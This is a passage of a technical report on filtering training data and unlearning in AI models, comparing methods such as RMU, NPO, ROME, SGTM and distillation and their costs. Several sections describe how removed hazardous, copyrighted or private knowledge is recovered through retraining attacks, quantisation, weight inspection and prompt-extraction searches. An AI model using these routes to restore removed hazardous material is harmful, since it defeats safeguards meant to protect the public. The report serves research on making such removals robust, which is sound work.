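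These models were too small to test on WMDP, so the results are based on how well they predict text. The researchers also expect that users could supply the missing knowledge in the prompt, as they could with a model trained on filtered data.

SGTM also changes who can do the removal. A dataset curator can run a filter, but only the developer controls which weights a document changes, so the curator's role is to supply labels. The unwanted documents stay in the training data, and until the final step the developer has a model that has learned from them. This could be useful for hazardous subjects, because one training run produces a full version for trusted researchers and a reduced one for everyone else. It doesn't help a person who objects to any use of her data, since the model still trains on it.

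### Restricted concepts in image generators

The information lost through filtering is easier to see with image generators, because a picture of a forbidden subject also contains lighting, materials and backgrounds that a model could learn from. In *Pristine Models*, Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to keep these and remove only the subject. In their method, a language model splits each restricted image's caption in two. One part names the restricted concept and goes to a restricted branch of the network. The other describes the rest of the scene and goes to a shared branch. After training, the developer detaches the restricted branch.

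In a small demonstration with handwritten digits, the researchers allowed the digits 0 to 4 and restricted 5 to 9. The allowed digits were all in thin strokes, while the restricted ones came in both thin and thick. After the researchers detached the restricted branch, the model no longer drew a 9, but it could draw a thick 4, which it had never seen.

They then trained on CC12M, a collection of about 12 million captioned web images, with 11 restricted categories, including weapons and well-known characters. About 38% of the images fell into at least one category. The table shows how often each model drew a restricted concept on request and how well it followed other prompts on two benchmarks.

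| Model | Drew the restricted concept | DPG-Bench | PRISM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all images | 56.4% | 84.2 | 5.59 |
| Trained on allowed images only | 5.9% | 79.3 | 4.79 |
| Pristine | 13.3% | 82.3 | 5.02 |

Pristine recovered about 60% of the quality lost to filtering on one benchmark and about 30% on the other, but it drew restricted concepts more than twice as often as the filtered model. A company might accept that trade-off for a cartoon character if an output filter catches the restricted images the model still draws, but hardly for sexual images of children. Even the filtered model complied with about 6% of requests for restricted concepts, perhaps because the automatic labelling missed some images.

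Sundara Rajan and colleagues also compared their method, Pristine, with unlearning on ImageNet, where they allowed 131 classes of dogs and related animals and restricted the other 869. The best of the unlearning methods still drew the restricted object 7% of the time and badly damaged the model's ability to follow prompts about dogs. Pristine almost never drew the restricted object and followed those prompts nearly as well as the model trained on everything. But 869 classes is a lot to unlearn, so the comparison is less informative for a developer that wants to remove one character.

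In a further test, they added the new branches to a finished model and retrained it on all the original data. The model stopped drawing recognisable restricted objects, but its attempts still looked more like real photographs of them than Pristine's did. Separating the material was therefore harder after training, even with all the original data and enough compute to retrain on it.

### Suppressing a subject during training

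Filtering alone leaves the removed documents unused, but *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used some of them to train the model against their subject. Like Rathi and Radford, Glarou and Jaggi chose medicine. They ranked documents by medical content and removed the most medical ones until a fifth of the tokens were gone. During training, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents after every 50 ordinary steps.

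The researchers trained models with between 113 million and 1.03 billion weights, then counted how many tokens of medical papers each needed to train on before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. At the largest size, the model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens, and the model with filtering and suppression needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. At the smallest size, the ratio was only 3. The researchers changed some settings at the largest size, so part of the last increase in the ratio may not be due to size. General performance fell only slightly, while performance on biology fell somewhat more than with filtering alone.

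They also found that suppression can look far stronger than it is. A training program keeps a running record of its recent adjustments to the model, which influences the next ones. When ordinary training and suppression shared one record, the model was extremely bad at medicine at the end of training, but nearly all of the extra damage disappeared within the first few steps of retraining. The model was also much worse at biology. With separate records, the model scored higher on medicine at first but resisted retraining better in most comparisons. A low score straight after removal is therefore weak evidence that the removal will last.

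Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model they had already filtered, and report that it took 0.15 million tokens to undo, compared with 0.10 million for filtering alone. This shows that unlearning on top of filtering adds a little resistance, about 30% to 50% across the four model sizes, so it does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*. EleutherAI similarly found that adding circuit breaking to its filtered models at best made them slightly harder to retrain. The other studies compare filtering and unlearning as alternatives, and filtering does better in each.

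| Study | Weights | Test of recovery | Filtering | Editing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | 6.9 billion | WMDP-Bio score | Not undone after about 300 million tokens | Less than a tenth as resistant |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Loss on medical papers | 1.5 times as many tokens as RMU for documents, 13 times for tokens | RMU used as the yardstick |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Loss on biology articles | 85 to 92 million tokens | 13 million tokens |
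| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Loss on medical papers | 0.10 million tokens | 0.15 million tokens, on a filtered model |

The studies disagree mainly over how much further training a filtered model can withstand before it regains what was removed. EleutherAI's models withstood some 3,000 times as many tokens as Glarou and Jaggi's. EleutherAI tested recovery with multiple-choice questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well their models predicted medical papers. A model can get better at predicting these papers by learning their standard phrases and layout, without learning the facts needed to answer multiple-choice questions. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Shilov and colleagues also measured prediction, and their filtered models withstood at least 85 million tokens.

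Much of the gap probably comes from how the researchers ran the attacks. Each step of Shilov and colleagues' attack used 260,000 tokens of biology text, more than Glarou and Jaggi needed in total. Glarou and Jaggi also chose, for each model, the learning rate that undid the protection with the fewest tokens. The token counts are useful for comparing methods within a study, but a developer can't use them to estimate how much text an attacker would need. Every protection Glarou and Jaggi tested eventually failed, and even the strongest failed after training on text equal to 0.01% of the original training data.

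### Why the experiments are about subjects, not people or books

In all of these experiments, researchers removed broad subjects or sets of concepts that they had chosen before training. A content filter needs examples of what to remove, and EleutherAI had thousands of papers that experts had already sorted, but nobody has a comparable collection about the sports club member. Sundara Rajan and colleagues accept that developers will still need unlearning to remove anything they identify after training.

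Her page would also be too small for these tests to detect. Biology made up 3.7% of the text in the Wikipedia experiment, enough that removing it could change an average. A page of 700 tokens would be about one part in 790 million of the training data for a *Deep Ignorance* model, and random differences between two training runs would hide any effect on a benchmark. A researcher would have to test for the page itself, for instance by giving many pairs of models its opening words and comparing how often they complete it. The audit by Sarmasarkar and colleagues, which added and removed random batches, is closer to such a test, but it used a small image classifier.

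Filtering mistakes also matter more for individual records than for whole subjects. EleutherAI's word list missed about 2% of the relevant test documents, and the filtered models still scored at chance on one version of WMDP-Bio. Removing most of the papers on a subject leaves a model with a poor grasp of it, but removing 98 of 100 copies of a novel still leaves two complete copies to train on.

False alarms are also easier to accept when a filter targets a subject rather than a person. More than half of the test documents that the word list flagged were harmless, but a developer can tolerate that error rate when hundreds of millions of other documents remain. A filter for the member's name would remove pages about everyone who shares it and miss a page that calls her only the club's treasurer.

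*Pristine Models* is the closest to a copyright case because its restricted concepts include characters such as SpongeBob. But a character appears in many pictures, and the developer has to know in advance which characters to restrict. Pristine also still requires copying the pictures for training, which an owner may object to. Curators can avoid having to recognise individual works by removing a whole website or a known collection of books, but none of these experiments measures how much of a book a model would still learn from copies and quotations elsewhere.

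## Tests of whether edited models have lost the material

Researchers check an edited model by asking it about the removed material and, in stricter tests, by trying to recover the material. Many edited models pass the first check, but few pass the stricter tests.

### How the main methods change the weights

Gradient ascent is ordinary training in reverse. Let p(y|x) be the probability that the model gives to y, the rest of a document, after reading x, its opening. Training normally increases log p(y|x), whereas gradient ascent minimises this quantity:

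L = average of log p(y|x) over the forget set

A logarithm can fall without limit, so the program has no natural stopping point. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, showed with a simple classifier that each step stays at full strength even after the classifier has stopped predicting the unwanted answer. In a language model, these continued steps damage its other abilities, and it soon writes gibberish.

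Their alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), pushes less as the model forgets. It minimises

L = (2/β) × average of log(1 + r^β) over the forget set

Here r is the probability of y under the edited model divided by its probability under the original, and β is a small positive number. For each document, an NPO step equals a gradient ascent step multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β), which is 1 at the start and approaches zero as r falls. Suppose β is 0.1 and the edited model gives each token of a 100-token passage half its original probability. The whole passage is then about 10^30 times less likely and the multiplier is about 0.002, so training has almost stopped lowering the passage's probability. The closer β is to zero, the more NPO behaves like gradient ascent.

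With either method, developers often add a term that rewards good predictions on the retain set. Zhang and colleagues got reasonable results when they used NPO with such a term to remove half of TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors. Removing even a tenth was difficult with earlier methods.

RMU works on the model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, write its loss as

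L = average of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² over the forget set + α × average of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² over the retain set

For a text x, h(x) is the vector of activations at one chosen layer of the edited model, and h₀(x) is the corresponding vector in the original. The vector u points in a random direction fixed at the start, c sets its length, and α sets the weight of the second part of the formula. The first part pushes activations for unwanted text towards the random vector, and the second keeps activations for other text close to their original values. Later layers then receive noise whenever the unwanted subject comes up, which lowers the model's confidence in its answers and makes them wrong or nonsensical. Dang and colleagues found that this works poorly in the middle and later layers, where the activation vector can be longer than c, and fixed the problem by adjusting c to that vector's length.

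ROME changes a single fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), which introduced it, treats part of a middle layer as a lookup table. A matrix of weights W turns a key k, the activations for a subject such as Pierre Curie, into a value v, which holds what the model recalls about him. The method first averages the key over several short texts that end with the subject's name. It then searches for a value that makes the model give the new answer without changing its general description of the subject. Finally, it calculates new weights:

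W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, here Wikipedia, and using it limits the edit's effect on other facts. Multiplying the edited layer's weights W′ by the subject's key k gives exactly the new value v. To delete a fact, an operator can overwrite it with a neutral answer.

After ROME edited a fact in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the new answer was more probable than the old one in nearly every case and in 96.4% of rephrased prompts. The correct answer was still more probable for 75.4% of prompts about similar subjects, compared with 78.1% before the edit and 40.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. However, ROME edits one fact at a time and works in only one direction. Changing the city in which the model places a landmark doesn't change its answer when asked for landmarks in that city.

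### Hazardous knowledge

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced the questions used in *Deep Ignorance*, also tested a forerunner of RMU. On Zephyr, a model with 7 billion weights, the edit reduced the score on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The score on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The researchers then trained simple classifiers to read the answers from the model's activations. The classifiers did only slightly better than chance, which the researchers took as a sign that the edit had done more than hide the information.

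Information can be in the weights without appearing in the activations. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal in terms of the weights. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If an edit has removed the answer, the edited weights should be the same as they would have been if the true answer were 1949. In symbols, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where U(θ) is the edited weights, Y is the answer, and I is mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one from the other.

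Directly measuring whether an edited model has lost the material would mean training models in worlds with different facts, so Deeb and Roger test this indirectly. They edit a model to forget 785 facts, retrain it on 628 of them, and test it on the other 157. They choose facts that don't help in guessing the others, such as the years of unrelated events, so if retraining brings back the 157 answers, the model must have retained them after the edit. EleutherAI, by contrast, attacked edited models by training them on papers about the removed subject, so the models could have learned some of the answers from the papers.

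Deeb and Roger edited the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 with three methods: gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU, and training on false answers. They then retrained the edited and original models in the same way and divided the edited model's accuracy on the 157 facts by the original's. For facts learned in pretraining, the ratio was at least 88% with every method, after no more than six passes over the 628 questions. The ratio somewhat overstates recovery because a model that only guesses still gets some answers right. Retraining recovered much of the targeted material even after an RMU edit so strong that the model's accuracy on questions about material it was meant to keep fell to 25%. Deeb and Roger also retrained the Zephyr model that the WMDP researchers had edited with RMU, and recovered most of the lost accuracy.

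A failed recovery is weaker evidence than a successful one. Deeb and Roger point out that a method could hide each fact in a separate part of the model, so retraining on some facts might not expose the others. Their test also needs a list of independent facts, so it can't measure whether a model has lost a skill such as programming.

### Copyrighted text

A developer removing books and articles has to consider exact wording as well as content. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) sets six criteria for an edited model. Three reflect what the owner of the text wants, which is that the model not reproduce the text, answer questions about it, or reveal that it was in the training data. The deployer also wants the model to keep its other knowledge and to cope with both large removals and repeated ones.

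The researchers fine-tuned a model on BBC articles published after it was built, then removed about 0.8 million tokens of them. They measured the first two criteria by how closely the model's words matched the original text or the correct answer, on a scale of 0 to 100. For the third, they compared the removed articles with similar articles that the model had never seen:

leakage = (A for the edited model − A for the retrained model) / A for the retrained model

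A is the chance that a randomly chosen removed article is harder for the model to predict than a randomly chosen unseen one. In a retrained model, A is about one half. A large negative leakage score means that the removed articles are still much easier to predict than unseen ones, and a large positive score means that they are much harder. Either result lets an outsider work out that the removed articles were in the training data.

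| Model | Reproduces removed articles | Answers questions on removed articles | Leakage | Answers questions on retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8% | 55.2 |
| Retrained without the articles | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0% | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2% | 0.0 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.4% | 0.0 |
| NPO with a retain term | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8% | 40.5 |
| NPO held close to the original on retained articles | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8% | 45.4 |

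The retrained model scores above zero because any two news reports share some words, so a score of zero is a warning sign. Gradient ascent comes closest to passing the leakage test, but only because the model can no longer answer anything. NPO with a retain term stops almost all copying, yet the model can still answer many questions about the removed articles. This may satisfy an owner who objects only to copying, but not one who wants the content removed.

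In tests on the Harry Potter novels, a model also largely stopped reproducing the text but still answered questions about the novels almost as well. The original model reproduced the text almost perfectly, scoring 99.8, compared with 14.3 for a model retrained without the books. The Who's Harry Potter method reduced the original model's score to 18.0, but its score on the questions fell only from 59.4 to 55.7. As the model writes, the method lowers the probability of words favoured by a second model that has trained more heavily on the books. It does not change the original model's weights.

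Suriyakumar, Sekhari and Wilson (2025) took this approach further in *UCD*. They fine-tuned two small models, one on the forget set and one on the retain set, and subtracted the difference between their predictions from the large model's predictions. On the BBC articles, with a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, this method scored 20.5 for copying and 43.9 for retained knowledge, compared with 21.0 and 46.2 for a retrained model. NPO with a retain term scored only 34.3 for retained knowledge.

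Of the methods tested, this one comes closest to matching retraining, but the large model still contains the articles. The operator also has to keep a small model trained specifically on the removed text and run it for every answer. For the articles' owner, this is closer to an output filter than to deletion.

Among methods that do edit the weights, the checkpoint method from Rezaei and colleagues did well on the Harry Potter part of MUSE, and they report less leakage than with existing methods. In these benchmarks, however, researchers add the unwanted text by fine-tuning, so a checkpoint from before that training is always available. For text used early in pretraining, the developer might have to return to a very early checkpoint.

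Fine-tuned text may also be easier to remove than pretraining text. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on invented birthdays and then edited them out. With two of the three editing methods, the birthdays were much harder to recover than pretraining facts had been. They suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. A good score on MUSE or TOFU may therefore be weak evidence that a method can remove a novel that appeared many times in the pretraining data.

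The choice of score can also mislead. Rezaei and colleagues give examples in which a model has forgotten a fact but repeats the format of the expected answer, so a test based on matching words records a failure. *Position* (2024), a critique of unlearning benchmarks, argues that many of them share properties that can make progress look greater than it is. In their 2026 survey, Xu and colleagues find that results depend on how researchers choose the forget set, the retained data and the recovery test. A developer that reports only one benchmark score leaves most of these problems unaddressed.

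### Private facts

The sports club member's request concerns a few facts about one person, and ROME was built for this kind of change. *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (2023) tested whether attackers could still extract facts after such edits. It counted a fact as extracted if the fact appeared among a limited number of guesses, here 20. This is a sensible standard for private data, since someone with 20 possible phone numbers can try them all.

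Attackers with access to the weights recovered the fact 38% of the time, and those who could only send prompts recovered it 29% of the time. A new defence reduced the 38% figure to 2.4% without further damaging the model's knowledge. Training on additional variations of the data was not an effective defence against prompts. This failure is more worrying for the member, because most people who look for her details will only be able to send prompts.

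The edit can also leave a trace. ROME adds a simple pattern to one matrix, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how to use that pattern to identify the edited layer and the kind of fact changed. An outsider with the weights could therefore learn that someone had altered a place of birth, for example, which draws attention to the information the edit was supposed to hide.

An edited model can also leak information about a person whose record was removed. Lee, Huang and colleagues give the example of a patient who has her record removed from a model that diagnoses a disease. If the edited model is abnormally bad at predicting her record, someone who already has a copy of it can infer that she was in the training data, and so probably had the disease. Editing the model more aggressively to remove her record would make this inference easier.

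Deeb and Roger's invented birthdays are closer to a database of people. In a further test, they set up the model so that the birthdays would stay in its first half, then edited only the second half. They tried to remove some people's birthdays and keep others, as a developer would after individual requests. Accuracy on the birthdays they tried to remove fell from 98% to 35%, then quickly rose to 83% with retraining. The test shows that an edited model can still contain facts about particular people that it no longer reliably gives, while continuing to give the same kind of facts about everyone else. It does not show how often this happens, because the researchers had arranged for the information to stay.

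### Recovery after compression

An edited model can recover removed material without an attacker's involvement. Deployers often quantise models, storing each weight less precisely to save memory. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that this can undo an edit. In the paper's main example, quantising the edited model raised its retention of the forgotten knowledge to about 89%.

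The cause is rounding. Suppose a weight was 0.5312 before the edit and 0.5308 after. If the compressed model stores weights only to the nearest tenth, both become 0.5. When this happens to most of the weights, the compressed edited model is nearly the same as the compressed original. A larger edit would survive rounding better, but developers want small changes so that the model keeps its other knowledge.

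Responsibility is harder to assign when quantising an edited model brings the material back. The developer may have tested the edit in good faith at full precision, and the deployer may have quantised the model only to save money, without knowing it had been edited. A developer that publishes weights can expect people to quantise them, so it could test quantised copies before release.

### Damage to neighbouring knowledge

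The WMDP researchers' edit left general scores almost intact but greatly reduced scores in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the material they had removed. Their retain set, the text used to preserve the model's other knowledge, was general Wikipedia text, which gave the model little training in distinguishing introductory virology from knowledge of how to make a weapon.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues measured this damage for several methods in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025). The table shows their results for removing biosecurity knowledge with a forget set compiled by experts. Representation rerouting is the technique behind circuit breaking.

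| Model | Edit | WMDP-Bio | MMLU | College biology | College medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | None | 67.5% | 59.6% | 72.9% | 57.8% |
| Mistral 7B | RMU | 30.9% | 56.9% | 60.4% | 44.3% |
| Mistral 7B | Representation rerouting | 28.0% | 59.4% | 69.7% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 71.0% | 63.8% | 74.3% | 63.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | RMU | 27.8% | 59.7% | 72.7% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | Representation rerouting | 29.2% | 53.7% | 57.6% | 43.0% |

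Rerouting did little harm to Mistral and a lot to Llama, while RMU did less damage to neighbouring subjects in Llama than in Mistral. A developer therefore can't assume that a method will behave the same way on its own model as it did on someone else's. The figures are also averages over the three best settings for each method, so a developer with less time for tuning might do worse.

Removing knowledge of one subject can also damage a model's performance on unrelated ones. When Zhu and colleagues used rerouting to remove cybersecurity knowledge from Mistral, the model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 50.2% to 3.7%. When they used textbook chapters written by a language model as the forget set, the score was 47.7%, and the edit removed slightly more of the unwanted knowledge. Generated chapters also worked better than extracts from the novels for removing knowledge of Harry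 Potter, so a developer may not need a copy of a book to make a model forget its plot. The Harry Potter test used multiple-choice questions and did not measure whether the model could still recite the text.

An edit can also change behaviour that neither the forget set nor the retain set covers. RMU normally uses a random vector, but *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced it with one associated with truthfulness. The edited models forgot the hazardous material and did better on a test of truthful answers. That improvement was deliberate and welcome, but a different vector might have an unwelcome effect. A deployer would therefore have to test an edited model on much more than the subject that the developer says it removed.

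### Many requests in a row

Deletion requests arrive over time, and each edit starts from weights that earlier edits have changed. Lee, Huang and colleagues divided 3.3 million tokens of news into four equal parts and removed them one after another. With each request, models edited with gradient ascent, NPO and their variants tended to lose substantially more of the knowledge they were meant to keep. Removing more text at once also did more damage, so waiting to combine requests did not solve the problem.

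The test used only four requests, which is few for a company with millions of users, but each covered about as much text as 1,100 pages like the sports club's. It therefore does not show what would happen after thousands of very small edits. Each change would be smaller, but there would be many more of them, and methods such as ROME handle only one fact at a time. SISA avoids a buildup of edits because it retrains shards instead.

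### Training a fresh model on an edited one

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) defend editing but accept that edited weights keep the material, and they propose discarding those weights. Their first experiment shows why output tests are inadequate. They trained one small model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and another on the same English alone. They then trained the first model to imitate the second until their outputs were almost identical, even on Korean text, so the first model would appear to have forgotten Korean in any test of outputs.

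When the researchers then trained both on Korean, the imitator relearned it much faster than the model that had never seen it learned it. A third model, which started from random weights and learned to imitate the English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. So the knowledge stayed in the old weights even when it did not show in the outputs, and it did not pass to a fresh model through those outputs.

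A developer doesn't normally have a perfectly filtered model to imitate, so the researchers used an edited model as the teacher and trained a fresh model to match its predictions. They tried this with gradient ascent plus a retain term, RMU, and a method that makes the teacher's predictions on unwanted text as uncertain as possible. In every case the fresh model resisted relearning better than the edited one, and in some cases nearly as well as a model trained on filtered data. The quality of the teacher mattered. When they tried to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, the RMU teacher was only 62% accurate on the arithmetic it was meant to keep, and the fresh model trained from it resisted relearning less than those trained from the other teachers.

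Starting from random weights is expensive, so they also developed a version called UNDO, which only partly erases the edited model:

new weights = (1 − α) × edited weights + α × β × random numbers

In UNDO, α, which ranges from 0 to 1, sets how much of the edited model to destroy, and β sets the strength of the noise. The damaged model then learns to match the edited model's predictions. Setting α to 0 leaves the model unchanged, while setting both α and β to 1 makes it start from scratch. Higher values of α gave more resistance to relearning but required more training. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute.

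Those results are for models with about 100 million weights and for material that is easy to separate, such as a language. When UNDO was used to remove hazardous knowledge from a 2-billion-weight version of Gemma 2, it made edits more resistant across seven kinds of attack. But the MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between resistance and general ability. Lee, Foote and colleagues think this was due to too little training, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. A developer with more data and compute might do better, but these experiments don't establish that.

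The method is close to filtering in practice, except that the edited teacher determines which knowledge the new model learns. The developer needs only a small labelled sample to make the edit, which helps when nobody can label the whole dataset. But the method requires large amounts of training text and compute, which a deployer that has only downloaded the weights is unlikely to have. In the small experiments, the fresh model still processed the unwanted documents while learning the teacher's predictions, so the same privacy objection applies as with SGTM.

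Many developers already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, so editing the large model first would add little work. The small model would be more resistant to attempts to recover the removed material than a model that was only edited, although it could also inherit any damage the edit did to the large model.

### When outsiders never get the weights

Nearly all of these recovery tests assume that someone can retrain the model or inspect its weights, which a user of a hosted chatbot can't do. The WMDP researchers designed their main test for an attacker who sees only the model's outputs, and Deeb and Roger agree that complete removal may be more than safety requires. If nobody outside the company can reach the hidden material, the company may reasonably care more about what the model will say than about what it still contains.

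Edits make hosted models harder to misuse. On an edited model with 34 billion weights, an automated search for prompts that would extract hazardous knowledge had not succeeded after 2,500 steps, while the same search took fewer than 50 steps on the original. Dang and colleagues also found RMU resistant to this kind of attack, because the noise in the activations gives the search little signal for improving its prompts. But Deeb and Roger cite later work in which people writing prompts by hand extracted information from RMU models that automated attacks had not. The 29% success rate for extracting single facts also came from attackers without access to the weights.

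Some providers let clients fine-tune a hosted model on their own data. These clients never hold the weights, but they can still cause the model to relearn removed material, deliberately or by accident. The provider would therefore have to check the clients' data or retest the model after fine-tuning. It would also have to repeat the tests whenever it compressed the model to save money.

Keeping the weights secret may not satisfy a privacy request, because the member asked the developer to delete her details and the weights may still contain them. The developer also has to keep the weights secret for as long as it uses the model. If it later publishes them, or someone steals them, it can't recall the copies to finish the removal.

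## What filtering and editing cost, and who pays

Developers accept edits that attackers can undo partly because an edit is so much cheaper than training a model again. How much cheaper depends on what the comparison includes. Training compute is the easiest part to estimate, with a common rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

Each *Deep Ignorance* model has about 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens, which should take about 2.3 × 10^22 operations. EleutherAI measured a higher figure, 3.1 × 10^22, mainly because its software repeated some calculations to save memory. Each run took about 15,600 processor-hours, or five days on 128 processors. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that an hour on a similar processor costs $1.50 to $3.00. At that price, each run would cost $23,000 to $47,000.

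### Building and running a filter

EleutherAI's most compute-intensive filter used 2.6 × 10^20 operations, or 0.83% of the compute for a training run. About two thirds of that went to language models that prepared examples for the classifier by labelling web pages and rewriting scientific papers as lectures, exams and articles. Running the finished classifier took less than a third. That share depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model trained on it, so the whole filter would use under 0.1% of the training compute for a model ten times larger trained on the same data.

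The 0.83% figure is too low because it leaves out work such as searching for listed terms, which runs on ordinary processors. The filtering took about a day and a half on a cluster of 80 high-end processors. If EleutherAI reserved the whole cluster, that is 2,880 processor-hours, or 18% of the processor time needed to train a model. Renting the cluster for that long would still be cheap, at $4,300 to $8,600.

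The human labels cost far more than the computing. EleutherAI built its filter partly from papers that experts had sorted for WMDP. WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, at least four times the rental price of the training run, but EleutherAI got the papers for free. Those papers made up about 74,000 of the 198,000 documents that trained the classifier, and language models produced or labelled the rest.

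Rathi and Radford avoided expert labelling by using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features that people can describe in words. A language model picked out the medical features, which they used to label tokens in a sample of documents. Labelling all the training data this way would have been too expensive, so they trained a classifier with 224 million weights to label the rest. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, and training takes about six. By that estimate, the classifier would add about 4% to the compute needed to train a model with 1.8 billion weights, and about 0.1% for one with 70 billion.

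### Useful text lost

A filter also deprives the developer of any harmless text it removes. EleutherAI's strong filter dropped 8.42% of the web documents. Another version ran a classifier on the same flagged documents and removed only those rated at least 50% likely to be relevant, which were 0.94% of the web documents. By the classifier's ratings, nearly nine in ten of the documents dropped by the strong filter, some 30 million, were probably harmless. The word list includes "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and "inactivated vaccine", which all appear in ordinary medical writing. With the strong filter, the score on MMLU fell from 44.9% to 43.2%.

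Whether the lost text matters depends on how much other text the developer has. EleutherAI made up for the removed text by repeating documents. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that when compute is plentiful and data is scarce, sufficiently large, well-trained models did best with no filter. It tested filters meant to raise the general quality of the data, so its results don't measure the effect of losing virology papers. But they suggest that a developer with a lot of compute and little fresh text would lose more from an overcautious filter.

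Filtering tokens instead of documents reduces the loss of related knowledge. Rathi and Radford trained a series of models with 521 million weights, removing between 3% and 50% of the tokens from the training data. For the same reduction in medical knowledge, token filtering reduced the models' knowledge of biology less than document filtering did.

### Mistakes found after training

A developer can check a filter against labelled documents beforehand, but can't see its effect on a model without training one. If the finished model has learned too much about the filtered subject, or too little about related ones, starting again means paying for another full run. EleutherAI's compute contract for all its pretraining runs came to $476,000, enough for 10 to 20 runs at the prices above. Some of those runs were scientific comparisons that a company could skip. It could also try its filter on small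 models first, although a larger model may learn from documents that a small one could not.

Two of the methods that act during training offer some protection against these mistakes, at extra cost. Shilov and colleagues found that an ordinary model needs about 5% less compute than an SGTM model to perform equally well on general text (they also give a figure of 6%). For a *Deep Ignorance* model, that difference would cost $1,200 to $2,800. SGTM still needs labels, so a developer would pay this in addition to most of the cost of a filter. But a developer that wants both a full and a reduced version of a model can train once with SGTM, instead of twice with filtering.

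The suppression method tested by Glarou and Jaggi adds one step of gradient ascent to every 50 ordinary steps, or about 2% more compute if the batches are the same size. It depends more heavily on the classifier, whose errors affect both the text the model trains on and the text used for suppression. Glarou and Jaggi did not vary the quality of the classifier, so the effect of a poor one is unknown.

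### What an edit costs

The training part of an edit takes very little compute. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, an RMU edit ran for at most 100 steps, each on four passages of up to 512 tokens, for a maximum of about 205,000 tokens of unwanted text. They didn't know in advance which settings would work, so they tried 72 combinations of settings and random seeds for each model and forget set. The whole search used at most 11 million tokens of unwanted text, so 10 million is a reasonable allowance for one carefully tuned edit. For a model with 6.9 billion weights, training on that many tokens takes 4.1 × 10^17 operations, about 1/55,000 of the original training, and costs less than a dollar.

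The forget set can cost much more than the edit. Zhu and colleagues say having experts build one may cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and they cite WMDP, which EleutherAI also used for its filter. For hazardous subjects, then, the expert labels cost the same whether a developer filters or edits.

Zhu and colleagues tried to avoid this expense by giving a small commercial language model only the name of a subject. The model divided the subject into ten areas, listed points about each for four levels of reader, and wrote 4,000 textbook chapters. The generated text worked as well as the expert set for Mistral, which scored 30.9% on WMDP-Bio after an RMU edit with either one. It worked less well for Llama 3, which scored 49.2% with the generated text and 27.8% with the expert set. A developer that saves money by generating its forget set therefore needs to spend more on testing.

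Testing can cost more than the edit. EleutherAI's attack, which trained models on the removed subject, used about 300 million tokens, 30 times as many as the edit in this example. The table shows what happens if a developer handles 1,000 erasure requests separately, with and without a 300-million-token recovery test for each. The dollar figures assume that cost rises in proportion to tokens.

| Job | Tokens | Share of a full run | Rental cost |
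|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 550 billion | 100% | $23,000 to $47,000 |
| One edit | 10 million | 0.002% | Under $1 |
| One edit with a recovery test | 310 million | 0.06% | $13 to $26 |
| 1,000 edits, no recovery tests | 10 billion | 1.8% | $430 to $850 |
| 1,000 edits, each with a recovery test | 310 billion | 56% | $13,000 to $26,000 |

The number of weights cancels out, because the developer would edit and retrain the same model. Retraining becomes cheaper when

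number of requests > training tokens / (edit tokens + test tokens)

In this example, the threshold is about 1,800 requests. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, like the first Apertus, it is about 48,000. In practice the threshold may be lower, since short jobs often use processors inefficiently. EleutherAI's attack took 34 processor-hours, four times what its token count implies. At that rate, the threshold for the smaller dataset drops to about 450 requests.

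A test of 300 million tokens would be excessive for one page about a sports club member. If the developer only asks the edited model questions about her, editing takes far less compute than retraining. But staff time may matter more than compute. If staff cost $50 an hour and spend two hours on each of 1,000 requests, the total is $100,000, more than twice the cost of retraining this model. Both methods require someone to find each person's pages, but editing also requires checking the model after every change.

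### Retraining the largest models

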